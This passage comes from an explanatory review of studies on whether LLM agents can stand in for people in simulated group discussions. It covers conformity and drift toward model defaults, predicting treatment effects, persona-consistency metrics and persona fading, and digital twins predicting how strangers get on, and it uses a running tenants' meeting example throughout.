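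This is compatible with the Korean result, because an average over balanced rooms can stay the same while individual rooms become more unanimous. Fadel and colleagues measured that loss of variety directly. Their discussions were also longer. Agents alone did nearly all their converging between the first and second rounds. In the second round, groups were only slightly less varied than agents alone, but they kept converging afterward, so three rounds may be too few to see most of the peer effect. However, the study used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

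How agents learn their peers' opinions may also matter. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions and examined the questions on which the copies disagreed. When the copies reconsidered without seeing each other's answers, 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that hadn't changed, 29% switched to match a peer's when the copies saw each other's answers without any reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the overall rate of change only from 47% to 51%. It is easier to count how many peers hold each view from a list of answers than from speeches like those in the Korean discussions. But exam questions have right answers, so another copy's answer is evidence of what is correct in a way that another person's preference about nuclear power is not.

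The size of the majority could also explain some of the difference. Conformity tests often show a model several peers who all disagree with it, while the Korean rooms usually started evenly split. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites an experiment on visual tasks in which an even split among peers nearly eliminated conformity.

An agent can also be both stubborn and easily swayed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a supposed second model. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first choice and 33% of the time when it couldn't. When it could see its first choice, it changed its answer only after opposing advice. A third of the trials contained such advice, so it must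 have changed its answer in about 39% of those.

Even the choice between counting opinion changes and measuring their size can affect the conclusion. In the study of British readers, the agents changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They would seem too easily swayed if we counted the changes, but too stubborn if we measured their size.

### An experiment that could decide

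To separate drift toward the model's default from peer influence, an experiment has to make the two move an agent's opinion in opposite directions. Suppose the model's default for the highest acceptable rent rise is 3%, measured by asking it many times without a persona. Researchers could recruit tenants who would accept 5%, tell their agents so, and show each agent remarks written in advance.

| Other participants' position | If only drift matters | If only peers matter |
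|---|---|---|
| Nobody else speaks | Falls towards 3% | Stays at 5% |
| All want 3% | Falls towards 3% | Falls towards 3% |
| All want 7% | Falls towards 3% | Rises towards 7% |

The difference between the last two rows measures the peers' influence. If agents end at 3.5% when their peers want 3% and at 4.5% when their peers want 7%, the peers' influence is one percentage point, even though the agents moved down both times.

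The researchers should repeat this with bare figures, with arguments that contain no figures, and with both. They should also vary whether the other participants agree among themselves and whether the prompt reminds the agent of its 5%. The real tenants should go through the same conditions, because only their responses can show how much the other participants should influence the agents. Suppose the agents' answers differ by one point. If the tenants' answers differ by two points, the agents give their peers too little weight, and if the tenants' differ by half a point, too much.

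None of the studies above combines peers who disagree with the model's default, a condition without peers, and people who face the same choices. The experiment should also include questions where the model has no strong default, because the peer effect in the Korean rooms was largest where the personas had been divided. A dispute with a particular landlord over mould and a broken boiler may well be such a question.

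## Can a simulated group predict a decision without reproducing its members?

Even if every simulated meeting drifts towards the model's default, a comparison between two kinds of meeting may still be accurate. Suppose real groups of tenants accept a rent rise of 3% after a plain letter from the landlord and 5% after a letter that promises a new boiler, while simulated groups accept 6% and 8%. Every simulated decision is three points too high. But the promise adds two points in the simulated groups, as it does in the real ones, because the bias is the same after both letters and cancels when you subtract one result from the other.

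The treatment is what experimenters vary (here, the promise), and the treatment effect is the difference it makes. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated groups accurately predict treatment effects. If they do, researchers could try many ideas on agents and test only the promising ones on paid human participants. The team estimates that simulating 771 groups on three tasks costs about $980.

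### Three biases, with and without a leader

The human results come from *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, in which Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) studied three biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive.

| Bias | What participants judge | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory: people take more risks to avoid losses | Whether to save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 | Describing the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved |
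| Intentionality bias: people read bad outcomes as deliberate | Whether an adversary meant to cause a sinking | Whether anyone died |
| Reactive devaluation: people mark down an adversary's proposals | How good a trade agreement is | Who drafted it, for example China |

In the human experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as biased as individuals, with or without a leader. They had 760 people decide alone, 1,658 discuss the tasks in 406 groups of equals, and 1,555 discuss them in 365 groups where one member had the final say and the rest advised. The groups talked in online chatrooms.

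Zhu and colleagues then created one agent per group member, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In each round, all the agents read the chat so far and decided at the same time whether to write something or pass. Afterwards, each agent gave a private final answer. The group's decision was the median answer in peer groups and the leader's answer in leader-led groups.

Each persona came from a real participant's survey answers, but the researchers drew the personas without regard to who had been in which group. If the four tenants had been one of the human groups, the simulated version would have had the same size, roles and treatment, but an agent modelled on some other participant would have taken Ruth's place. The experiment can therefore test claims about groups in general, but not about Ruth or her group.

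### Right direction, unreliable size

The table compares the treatment effects in human and simulated groups. Two effects are in the same category if both are significantly positive, both are significantly negative, or neither is significant.

| Bias | Groups | Same direction | Same category | Significant difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Peers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prospect theory | Leader-led | Yes | Yes | Yes |
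| Intentionality | Peers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intentionality | Leader-led | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reactive devaluation | Peers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reactive devaluation | Leader-led | No | No | No |

The simulated groups got the direction right in five comparisons and the category right in four, but got direction, category and size all right in only two. The one wrong direction may be less serious than it looks, because the human effect in that comparison was not significant and could itself have the wrong sign by chance.

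Five out of six is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Guessing by coin flip would do at least as well 11% of the time, and anyone who had read about these biases could have predicted them. GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of them, since the epidemic task is a version of a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1981, and Kertzer and colleagues published their results before the model's training ended. Familiarity with a task can matter a lot. When Shao disguised a famous logic puzzle by replacing its letters and numbers with ordinary words, the share of simulated groups that agreed on the correct answer fell from 84% to 25% for a model in reasoning mode, though the disguised rule was also less natural, which may explain some of the drop.

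A simpler simulation might have predicted the groups' results at least as well. Zhu and colleagues also had agents answer alone, and these matched the human individuals' category for all three biases, showing prospect theory and intentionality bias but no significant reactive devaluation. Human groups were about as biased as individuals, so the lone agents' results could also serve as predictions for groups. Those predictions would be right in both comparisons where the simulated groups got the category wrong. However, the researchers chose the lone agents' persona format from four options partly because it matched these human results, and the other three formats matched only one or two of the three categories. Still, these results don't show that simulating the discussion improved the predictions.

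The two errors would have caused different problems for a researcher choosing what to test. The simulated peer groups showed no significant intentionality bias, so the researcher might have dropped a treatment that does affect people. The simulated leaders showed a significant effect of who drafted the trade agreement, so the researcher might have paid to test an effect that was not significant among human leaders.

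### Who responds, and who disagrees

Agents can reproduce the average effect of a treatment while misrepresenting which people respond to it. Zhu and colleagues ran 108 checks on whether a characteristic such as ideology or education changed how strongly someone responded to a treatment. Humans and agents matched in 91 of them (84%), but in all 91 neither group showed a significant difference. The agents reproduced none of the six significant differences found in the human data, and they showed eleven that the human data did not.

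Always predicting "no difference" would have matched 102 of the 108 checks. At the usual 5% threshold, about five checks would look significant by chance alone, so the human data may have contained almost no real differences. As the researchers acknowledge, the 84% is therefore no evidence that the agents can identify who responds more strongly.

They also measured how much members still disagreed after the discussion. The figures below are the average variance of final answers within a group, where 0 means unanimity.

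| Bias | Human peers | Agent peers | Human leader-led | Agent leader-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Intentionality | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Reactive devaluation | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The agents' answers were more alike than people's on two tasks and more varied on the epidemic task. In peer groups, people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision instead of their own view, so the human figures probably understate private disagreement. If so, the agents' excess agreement on the two tasks is larger than it appears, and their excess disagreement on the epidemic task is smaller. The comparison covers only 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of groups, because in the others at least one agent gave no usable answer.

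The transcripts suggest why the agents agreed so much about the sinking. The agents kept returning to the scenario's phrase "without further information" and treated the deaths as weak evidence of intent. If every agent reads the phrase in the same cautious way, the group will agree and the treatment will have little effect.

Agents also rarely changed their positions in the transcripts that the researchers examined, whereas up to half of the agents changed sides in the Korean simulations. The prompt may explain the difference. It told agents here to "stay in character", and Jang and colleagues found that a single line stating an agent's side prevented most changes.

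Matching each agent to the person it replaces would not necessarily fix the disagreement. Shao did so, and the agent groups still reached consensus too often. With one of the models, Qwen3-14B, groups improved on their starting answers about as often as human groups did (38% against 41%). A researcher who checked only that figure would have missed that 66% of the Qwen groups were unanimous, compared with 24% of the human groups. (The 24% counts people who never spoke as keeping their last recorded answer, which exaggerates the gap.)

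### Correcting the simulation with human data

A biased simulation might still be useful in combination with a small human experiment. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a method called prediction-powered inference. The version with an adjustable weight is

corrected effect = human effect in the sample + λ × (simulated effect for everyone − simulated effect for the sample).

Suppose a researcher has the profiles of 400 tenants but can test the boiler letter on only 100. Among those 100, the promise adds 2 points to the rise they would accept. The effect estimated from the agents is 5 points for the same 100 tenants and 4 points for all 400. With λ set to 1, the corrected effect is 2 + (4 − 5), or 1 point.

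The agents greatly exaggerate the effect, but both simulated figures contain the exaggeration, so it largely cancels. This leaves the agents' prediction that the 100 sampled tenants respond more strongly than tenants in general. The correction therefore helps only if differences between agents resemble differences between people, even though the target is an average.

The researchers estimated the best λ from the human sample. The best λ is larger when the agents' answers vary from person to person as the human answers do. The typical estimate was only 0.11 to 0.12, and a weight of 0.12 would move the human estimate in the example from 2 points to 1.88. The table shows the average error, measured against the result from all the human participants.

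| Share of human results used | Human data alone | With full correction (λ = 1) | With estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.151 | 0.184 | 0.150 |
| 25% | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The full correction made the estimates worse. The estimated weight improved them by less than 0.001. At the 25% level, that is about the same gain as adding 2% more participants, or fewer than five people in a sample of 190. Combining the simulation with human data gives much less error than the raw simulation, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the human data. The comparison with human data alone covered only people who decided by themselves, so the correction's value for groups is unknown.

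They also tried the full correction on deliberately lopsided samples, such as ones with too many conservatives, where you might expect it to help most. Across 120,000 random samples, it adjusted the estimate in the right direction 54% of the time and reduced the error 41% of the time. On average, it made the estimates less accurate at every sample size. One possible reason is that conservatives and liberals respond similarly to these treatments, so a lopsided sample already gives nearly the right answer.

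### Party loyalty in money games

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) came closer to matching the size of human effects in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. The groups are Democrats and Republicans, and the agents never interact. Each agent makes one decision about a partner whom the prompt describes only by party. In the dictator game, the agent chooses how much of $10 to give the partner. In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the agent sends, and the partner may return some of it.

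The agents ran on models that had learned to continue text but had not been trained further as chat assistants. Moon and colleagues argue that chat training narrows the range of people a model can imitate. They had models invent life stories in answer to interview questions, then paired each real participant with the story whose demographic details fitted best. They also told the agents what year it was and filtered out inconsistent responses.

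The partisan gap is how much more players give to a partner from their own party. The results are for Mistral-Small, the model studied most closely. The figures are in dollars, except in the 2015 study, which used raffle tickets.

| Study | Democrats: human | Democrats: agents | Republicans: human | Republicans: agents | Average: human | Average: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, 2014 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
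| Dictator, 2019 | 2.46 | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Trust, 2015 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Trust, 2019 | 2.11 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.75 |

The averages are impressively close, but partly because errors cancel. In all four studies, the agents' gap is too large for one party and too small for the other. In the 2019 trust game, Democrats had the larger gap among humans and Republicans had it among agents. (Across the two trust studies, the human difference between the parties was not statistically significant, so the true order is uncertain.)

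The amounts themselves can also be wrong. In the 2014 dictator game, agents gave about 70 cents too much on average, an error as large as the partisan gap they reproduced. As with the boiler letter, the error cancels when you compare gifts to the two parties.

The match also depends on the settings. The average gap in the 2014 dictator game was 0.33 with neither the year nor the filter, and 0.14 with the year alone. Moon and colleagues compared these settings on the same human studies they were trying to reproduce, so the method may do less well on a new study.

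Moon and colleagues then used the agents to investigate why the human gap in the dictator game rose from 0.67 in 2014 to 2.40 in 2019. The researchers who ran the 2019 study had suspected growing partisanship, but the two studies also differed in their instructions and recruitment. When Moon and colleagues simulated every combination, switching to the 2019 instructions widened the gap by 1.18 and changing the year widened it by 0.40. The 2019 instructions repeated the partner's party in the final question, which could well have widened the gap. The human studies can't confirm this because the year, instructions and recruitment all changed between them. To test it, a new experiment could give both sets of instructions to people in the same year.

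### Which uses need accurate individuals?

The answer depends on what someone wants to do with the simulation.

| Use | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing which letter to test on real tenants | The direction of the average effect |
| Estimating how much the letter will change the agreed rise | The size of the average effect |
| Predicting the agreed rise | The decision under that letter |
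| Predicting how often groups will fail to agree | How much members differ |
| Choosing which tenants should get the letter | Who responds more strongly |
| Sending an agent in Ruth's place | Ruth's own choices |

The evidence best supports using simulations to choose what to test, because the human experiment that follows can expose a wrong prediction. Even for this purpose, researchers still need to show that they can use simulated groups to distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones, using unpublished experiments and many more than three tasks. The evidence on predicting the size of an effect is mixed, with encouraging results from the money games but not from the foreign-policy groups.

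How much the members matter also depends on the mechanism, as it did with the repair fund. If the tenants must decide unanimously, any one of them can block an agreement, and a simulation whose agents are too alike will predict agreements that real groups would not reach.

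## Does talking like a person show that an agent represents them?

Suppose Ruth's agent writes in her short, dry sentences and complains about the boiler as she would, but accepts a 6% rent rise when she would have held out for 4%. Someone reading the transcript might well recognise Ruth, but she would still have to pay the extra rent. Several methods score the conversation itself, and this agent could do well on all of them.

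### Three ways to score the talk

*EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with PersonaChat, a collection of chats between pairs of people playing short written personas, and calculates three scores.

1. Adherence: a search program gets a persona and a pile of conversations, only one of which belongs to it, and ranks them by how well they fit. It earns 1 if the right conversation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. With 1,000 wrong conversations in the pile, the human conversations average about 0.3.
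2. Consistency: a program compares two samples of text by their four-character sequences and judges whether the same persona produced both.
3. Naturalness: a language model labels pairs of statements by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The score is 0.565 × coherence between successive turns + 0.126 × (1 − rate of contradicting the persona) + 0.309 × (1 − rate of self-contradiction).

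Eval4Sim then compares each score with the human level and penalizes a simulation for scoring above it as well as below. A simulation's adherence is 0.80 if its search scores are 20% below the human ones for every size of pile, and also 0.80 (1/1.25) if they are 25% above. Penalizing high scores makes sense because an agent that keeps starting sentences with "As a teacher, I..." is easy to identify but doesn't talk like a teacher.

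A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Of ten sets of simulated conversations, those by the model Qwen3 14B came closest to the human level of consistency (0.976) but ranked ninth for naturalness (0.892). The best overall score was 0.951. This is hard to interpret because Bao and colleagues didn't score a second set of human conversations against the first, and real conversations might also score below 1.

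*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that scores how well a reply fits a persona, one reply at a time. A language model reads the reply and answers three multiple-choice questions about what the speaker is trying to do, how they treat the other person, and how they word things. For an agreeable persona, the options for the second question are roughly "warm and accommodating", "unclear" and "blunt". The score is the average probability that the model gives to the options that fit the persona, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 give a score of 0.8.

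Li and colleagues designed PRISM because language-model judges often overrate fluent replies that are out of character. On their hardest test, PRISM running on the open model Qwen2.5 ranked the in-character reply above both alternatives 68% of the time. GPT-5.4, which reasoned before giving each reply a single rating out of 5, did so 47% of the time. Much of that gap probably comes from ties, which are common on a five-point scale and count as failures here. When replies are compared in pairs and a tie earns half a point, PRISM scores 81% and GPT-5.4 scores 79%.

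*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses a method borrowed from interrogators. An AI questioner asks the agent ten basic questions about topics such as age, work and family, then 40 more that build on its earlier answers, and finally repeats the first ten. It also searches the web to check what the agent says about real places and institutions. Chained questions can expose contradictions that appear only when three or more answers are compared. One agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then said they had married in 2018.

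The researchers questioned 63 people and eight groups of agents. The table shows the people and three of the agent groups. The Twin-2K-500 agents are built from the questionnaire data described earlier, the Nemotron agents have invented personas that match national statistics, and the Character.ai agents play public figures on a commercial service.

| | Answers that contradict nothing earlier | Questions that get a real answer | Turns with a checkable claim |
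|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% | 51% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 98% | 38% | 16% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 44% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 66% |

Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, but all eight gave fewer real answers. PICon combines the two rates so that an agent can't get a high score by dodging questions. However, an agent that speaks for a real person should sometimes decline to answer. A twin built from survey answers may lack the name of its person's spouse, for example, and declining is better than making one up.

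### An agent that passes and decides wrongly

| Method | What it can detect | Why Ruth's agent could pass after accepting 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Eval4Sim | A missing or overdone persona, an unsteady style, disjointed replies | Accepting an offer is a natural reply, and the agent can do it in her style |
| PRISM | A manner that doesn't fit the persona | If her persona is agreeable, giving way politely fits it |
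| PICon | Contradictions, false claims about the world, unstable answers | The agent may never have mentioned a limit of 4% |

Eval4Sim could detect the mistake if Ruth's persona stated her limit, because accepting 6% would contradict it. But that would be one contradiction among many pairs of statements, and those pairs count toward the part of the naturalness score with the smallest weight.

PICon would also miss some details that an agent makes up. It checks claims about the outside world, but not whether an agent's claims about itself are true of the person it represents. If Ruth's agent made up mould in her bathroom and described it the same way every time, PICon would not flag it.

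None of the three studies tested whether agents with higher scores also make choices closer to people's. They may not, since Ye and colleagues found that training agents on a person's speech did not improve the agents' predictions.

### Staying in character

An agent may also sound like a person at first and gradually stop. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or had no persona. Each described a working day to a neutral listener over 18 turns. At three points, the agent filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three of the seven models rated what it had said so far. Both scores range from 0 to 36.

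| Persona | Self-rating, turn 6 | Self-rating, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-ratings barely changed, while the observers saw less and less of the persona. An agent can consult its persona whenever it fills in a questionnaire, so its answers needn't reflect how it has been talking. Self-ratings and behavior also differed in the models without a persona, which reported moderate symptoms that observers hardly saw. Questionnaires are therefore an unreliable way to test a digital twin. Ruth's agent, for example, could answer a survey about her correctly at the end of a meeting in which it had stopped behaving like her.

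Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the agents may have moved to topics that gave them fewer chances to show symptoms. The observers may also have judged longer transcripts differently. A follow-up from the same group rated each stretch of four turns separately to address the second problem, and the persona still faded. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models played students with ADHD, and tried several ways to keep them in character. The scale here runs from 0 to 54.

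| What the agent received during the conversation | First check | Last check | Reduction in the rate of later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A reminder to follow its persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The whole persona again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instructions about specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

(The ranges cover two versions, one that intervened on a fixed schedule and one that intervened when the score had moved too far. The timing made no clear difference overall.)

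The 87% figure covers only the period after the second check, when the interventions could begin to work. Between the first and last checks, agents with specific instructions lost 7.7 points and agents without help lost 19.9, so the total fall was about 61% smaller with specific instructions.

The most successful method also had an advantage in the scoring. A separate model saw which questionnaire items had changed and wrote instructions to correct them, and the researchers then measured success on the same items. The corrections aimed to restore the agent's own behaviour at the first check, not to match a real student's, and as Leins and colleagues put it, "stability is not validity". If an agent had exaggerated its symptoms from the start, the corrections would have preserved the exaggeration.

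Neither study asked people with ADHD to have the same conversations, so we don't know how much of the fading is unrealistic. A real student might spend the first few minutes on how distracted they were in class and then talk about something else. Similarly, Ruth may arrive at a meeting furious and calm down after twenty minutes. If someone kept correcting her agent back to her opening mood, it would drift less but represent her less faithfully.

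### Too tidy to be people

Simulated meetings also tend to go more smoothly than real ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) took 300 extracts from real meetings and debates. For each extract, they gave a model the preceding 30 turns and a summary of the earlier conversation, and had it write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. Another model then counted ten kinds of awkward behaviour in the real and simulated conversations. The table shows the average number per 30 turns for eight of them. The simulations in the table were written one turn at a time by GPT-4.1, either with an ordinary prompt or after fine-tuning on human conversations.

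| Behaviour | People | Ordinary prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Not answering the question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |

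The exact counts are unreliable. In a sample that five people also labelled, the judge found 42 unclear remarks while the people found about 10 on average, and 12 interruptions while they found about 33. But the same judge read both the real and simulated conversations, so the column of zeros still suggests a large difference.

When the prompt listed the ten behaviours and asked for them about as often as they occurred in the preceding conversation, GPT-4.1 overcompensated and produced far too many. On a consistency scale from 1 to 10, the judge gave the real conversations 5.2 and GPT-4.1's 1.3. With ordinary prompts, the three models tested scored between 8.2 and 9.8.

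The fine-tuned model scored 5.3, almost exactly the human level, but it repeated itself about five times as often as people did. In one passage, its characters did little except agree with each other ("Exactly", "That's right", "Alright"). The overall scores probably matched because the model produced more repetition and redundant information than people did but less of most other awkward behaviours, and these differences offset each other.

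Awkward behaviour can change what a group decides. If Pavel thinks the landlord has offered a new boiler only to him, the tenants may spend ten minutes sorting that out and run out of time to discuss the rent. A simulation without misunderstandings would not produce a meeting like that. In one example from Kamoi and colleagues, the simulated participants got through several topics and closed the meeting within the 30 turns.

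A more consistent agent is therefore not necessarily a better simulation, because an agent that never contradicts itself differs from almost everyone it could represent. The people Kim and colleagues questioned contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers, and participants in the interview study often changed their survey answers within two weeks.

Matching how often a person contradicts themselves isn't enough either, because it matters what they contradict themselves about. Suppose Ruth says she will never pay more than 4%, then agrees to 5% when Joan explains that she can't face a dispute this year. An agent that sticks to 4% is more consistent than Ruth but gets her decision wrong. If it also gives two different dates for the boiler's last repair, it contradicts itself as often as she does, but it still gets her decision wrong.

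### Agents that change what people write

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, measured how varied simulated discussions are. They had GPT-5.2 add 15 comments to each of 120 Reddit threads, either as a generic participant or with personas that combined a writing style found among real users with an age group and a gender. They compared the meanings of pairs of comments within each thread. Higher similarity means the comments cover a narrower range of ideas.

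| | Average similarity between comments | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Generic agents | 0.541 | 79 |
| Agents with personas | 0.458 | 36 |
| People | 0.225 | 34 |

The personas removed nearly all of the difference in length between the agents' comments and people's, but only about a quarter of the difference in how similar the comments were to one another. Making an agent write like a Reddit user seems easier than making a group of agents say as many different things as a group of people. The agents' comments also remained more positive and much less toxic than people's.

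Using one model for every participant may be part of the cause. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents running on various models write all the posts, average similarity was 0.321, which is closer to the human figure. However, the Moltbook threads were about different topics.

Chakraborty and colleagues then ran a live experiment in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days. Three threads had only people, three had people and generic agents, and three had people and agents with personas. After every two human comments, one of the agents had a chance to reply. The researchers told all the students that AI might take part.

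| | People only | With generic agents | With persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the students' own posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Students who posted and got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The agents' presence led the students to write about a wider range of subjects, though they posted about as often as before. Nobody could have predicted this from the agents' writing alone, because agents in the Reddit simulation were more repetitive than people and might have been expected to make a discussion narrower.

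The study used three threads of each kind and one harmless topic, so it gives weak evidence about how large the effect is. The agents also joined the students without replacing anyone, so the effect may come from getting more replies, whoever writes them. Adding threads in which people reply as often as the agents did would help separate the two explanations.

Even so, the result is a problem for any test that relies on the other participants saying the same things when an agent replaces a person. In a human-history test, Ruth's agent responds to what Omar, Joan and Pavel wrote when the real Ruth was there. If they write differently when the agent is there, the test measures its accuracy in conversations it may never face. In the live half of the test plan for the tenants, researchers should therefore compare what the three remaining people say with what people say in the all-human groups.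 If the two differ, a good score on the all-human transcripts is weaker evidence that the agent would speak as Ruth does in a meeting it attends.

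## Can two people's agents predict how the people themselves will get on?

If Ruth needs a flatmate, a matching service could have her agent talk to the agents of a hundred strangers, then introduce her to the people whose agents got on best with hers. A dating app called Volar, which launched in late 2023, did something similar. According to Scientific American, it let people's AI versions flirt as a screening step before a date. The app closed in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that in May of that year Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, imagined users' "dating concierges" going on dates with each other so that "you don't have to talk to 600 people."

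To predict how two people will get on, their agents have to hold roughly the conversation the people would have had, and then judge it as the people would. An agent could do the first well and the second badly. For example, Ruth's agent might chat to a drummer's agent just as Ruth would, but fail to predict that she couldn't live with a drummer. Ye and colleagues tested the two abilities separately by comparing simulated first conversations with real ones between the same people.

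### Real calls to check against

The real conversations come from *The CANDOR corpus* (2023), a collection of recorded video calls. Reece, Cooney and colleagues recruited Americans online during 2020 and paid them $15 each to talk to a stranger for at least 25 minutes, as if they had just met at a social event. They paired people by availability and ignored demographics, so the corpus includes many pairs that a matching service would not have suggested. Afterwards, participants rated how much they liked their partner from 1 to 7.

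Ye and colleagues built twins of the 710 people in the 355 held-out calls, using those people's other calls. They made four versions of every twin and ran each pair four times per version, for 5,680 simulated calls. After each call, both twins privately answered the same question about liking. The researchers scored each answer as the average of the ratings from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the model gave to each rating, so a model that split its probability equally between 4 and 5 scored 4.5. They then averaged the scores over both twins and all four runs, and compared the result with the average of the two people's real answers.

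Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orders rather than amounts. Here is an invented example with four pairs.

| Pair | People's average | Rank | Twins' average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 1 | 4.6 | 2 |
| B | 6.5 | 2 | 4.8 | 1 |
| C | 6.0 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 |
| D | 5.0 | 4 | 4.1 | 4 |

With n pairs and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here it is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15), or 0.8. The twins' ratings are all far too low, but the correlation is still high because it depends only on their order, which is nearly right.

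### Close to the real call, and to a questionnaire

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| The twins' personas, no call | 0.218 |
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Simulated call | 0.277 |
| Real call, read by the same model | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and past ratings | 0.330 |

The past ratings cover how much each person had liked their other partners, been liked by them and enjoyed those calls. The basic twins were not given these ratings.

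All these correlations are modest. If liking followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.277 would mean that the simulated calls correctly predict, about 59% of the time, which of two pairs of strangers liked each other more. Questionnaires and past ratings would do so about 61% of the time.

The real call was not significantly more informative than the simulated one. The difference was 0.044, with a 95% interval from −0.051 to 0.142, so the simulation may have lost anywhere from nothing to more than two fifths of what the model gets from the real call. The simulated call scored 0.035 higher than the questionnaires and 0.053 lower than past ratings, but these differences are also too small to rely on, because a single correlation from 355 pairs is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The simulated call's score of 0.277 also comes from the exploratory second round. In the first round it scored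 0.231, slightly below the questionnaires.

The simulated calls seem to contain information that the questionnaires and past ratings lack. The twins' ratings and the people's still correlated at 0.156 (interval 0.047 to 0.262) after the researchers removed what those two sources predict from both. But adding the simulated call to the statistical prediction raised its accuracy on new pairs by only 0.026 (−0.028 to 0.077), which is not significant. Adding the real call raised it by just 0.028. Some of the new information is lost because its weight in the combined formula has to be estimated.

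The 0.321 from real calls is a ceiling only for this model reading text, and a call may reveal more than its transcript does. Other models do about as well. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) had four models rate 1,636 calls from the same collection. Their best correlations with a broader score of how successful participants found the call were 0.28 from transcripts and 0.32 from audio. When picking the more successful of two calls, the models were right less than 70% of the time, while always choosing the longer call was right 61% of the time. Ye and colleagues cut both real and simulated calls at about 1,300 words, so their model couldn't rely much on length.

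### Swapping the personas and the calls

A twin's rating could come from its persona alone. For example, a warm person's twin might give a high rating whatever happened in the call. To test this, Ye and colleagues changed what the model read before rating.

Swapping in another pair's call reduced the correlation from 0.321 to 0.090 for real calls and from 0.277 to −0.038 for simulated ones. Removing the persona, or replacing it with someone else's, left most of the correlation intact. The persona without any call gave a correlation of 0.218, which fell to 0.014 after removing what the questionnaires and past ratings predict. So anything the twins add beyond the questionnaires and past ratings comes through the conversation.

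It may still come from the personas. The swaps changed what the model was given when it produced a rating, but the twins in each simulated call had their own personas throughout. If Ruth's persona makes her twin funny, the transcript will be funny, and that can affect the rating even if the model isn't given her persona.

The swaps also don't show that the twins detected how well two people suit each other. A pair may like each other because both are generally likeable, or because of something particular to the two of them (the pair effect, which the social relations model calls the relationship effect). One to three past ratings measure a person's general likeability only roughly, so the simulated call may just be a better measure of it. Researchers could test whether twins detect the pair effect by pairing Ruth's twin with different partners and checking whether the predictions track how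 much she actually likes each one. That would require people who had each met several others, but in this test each person had only one held-out call.

### Who liked whom more?

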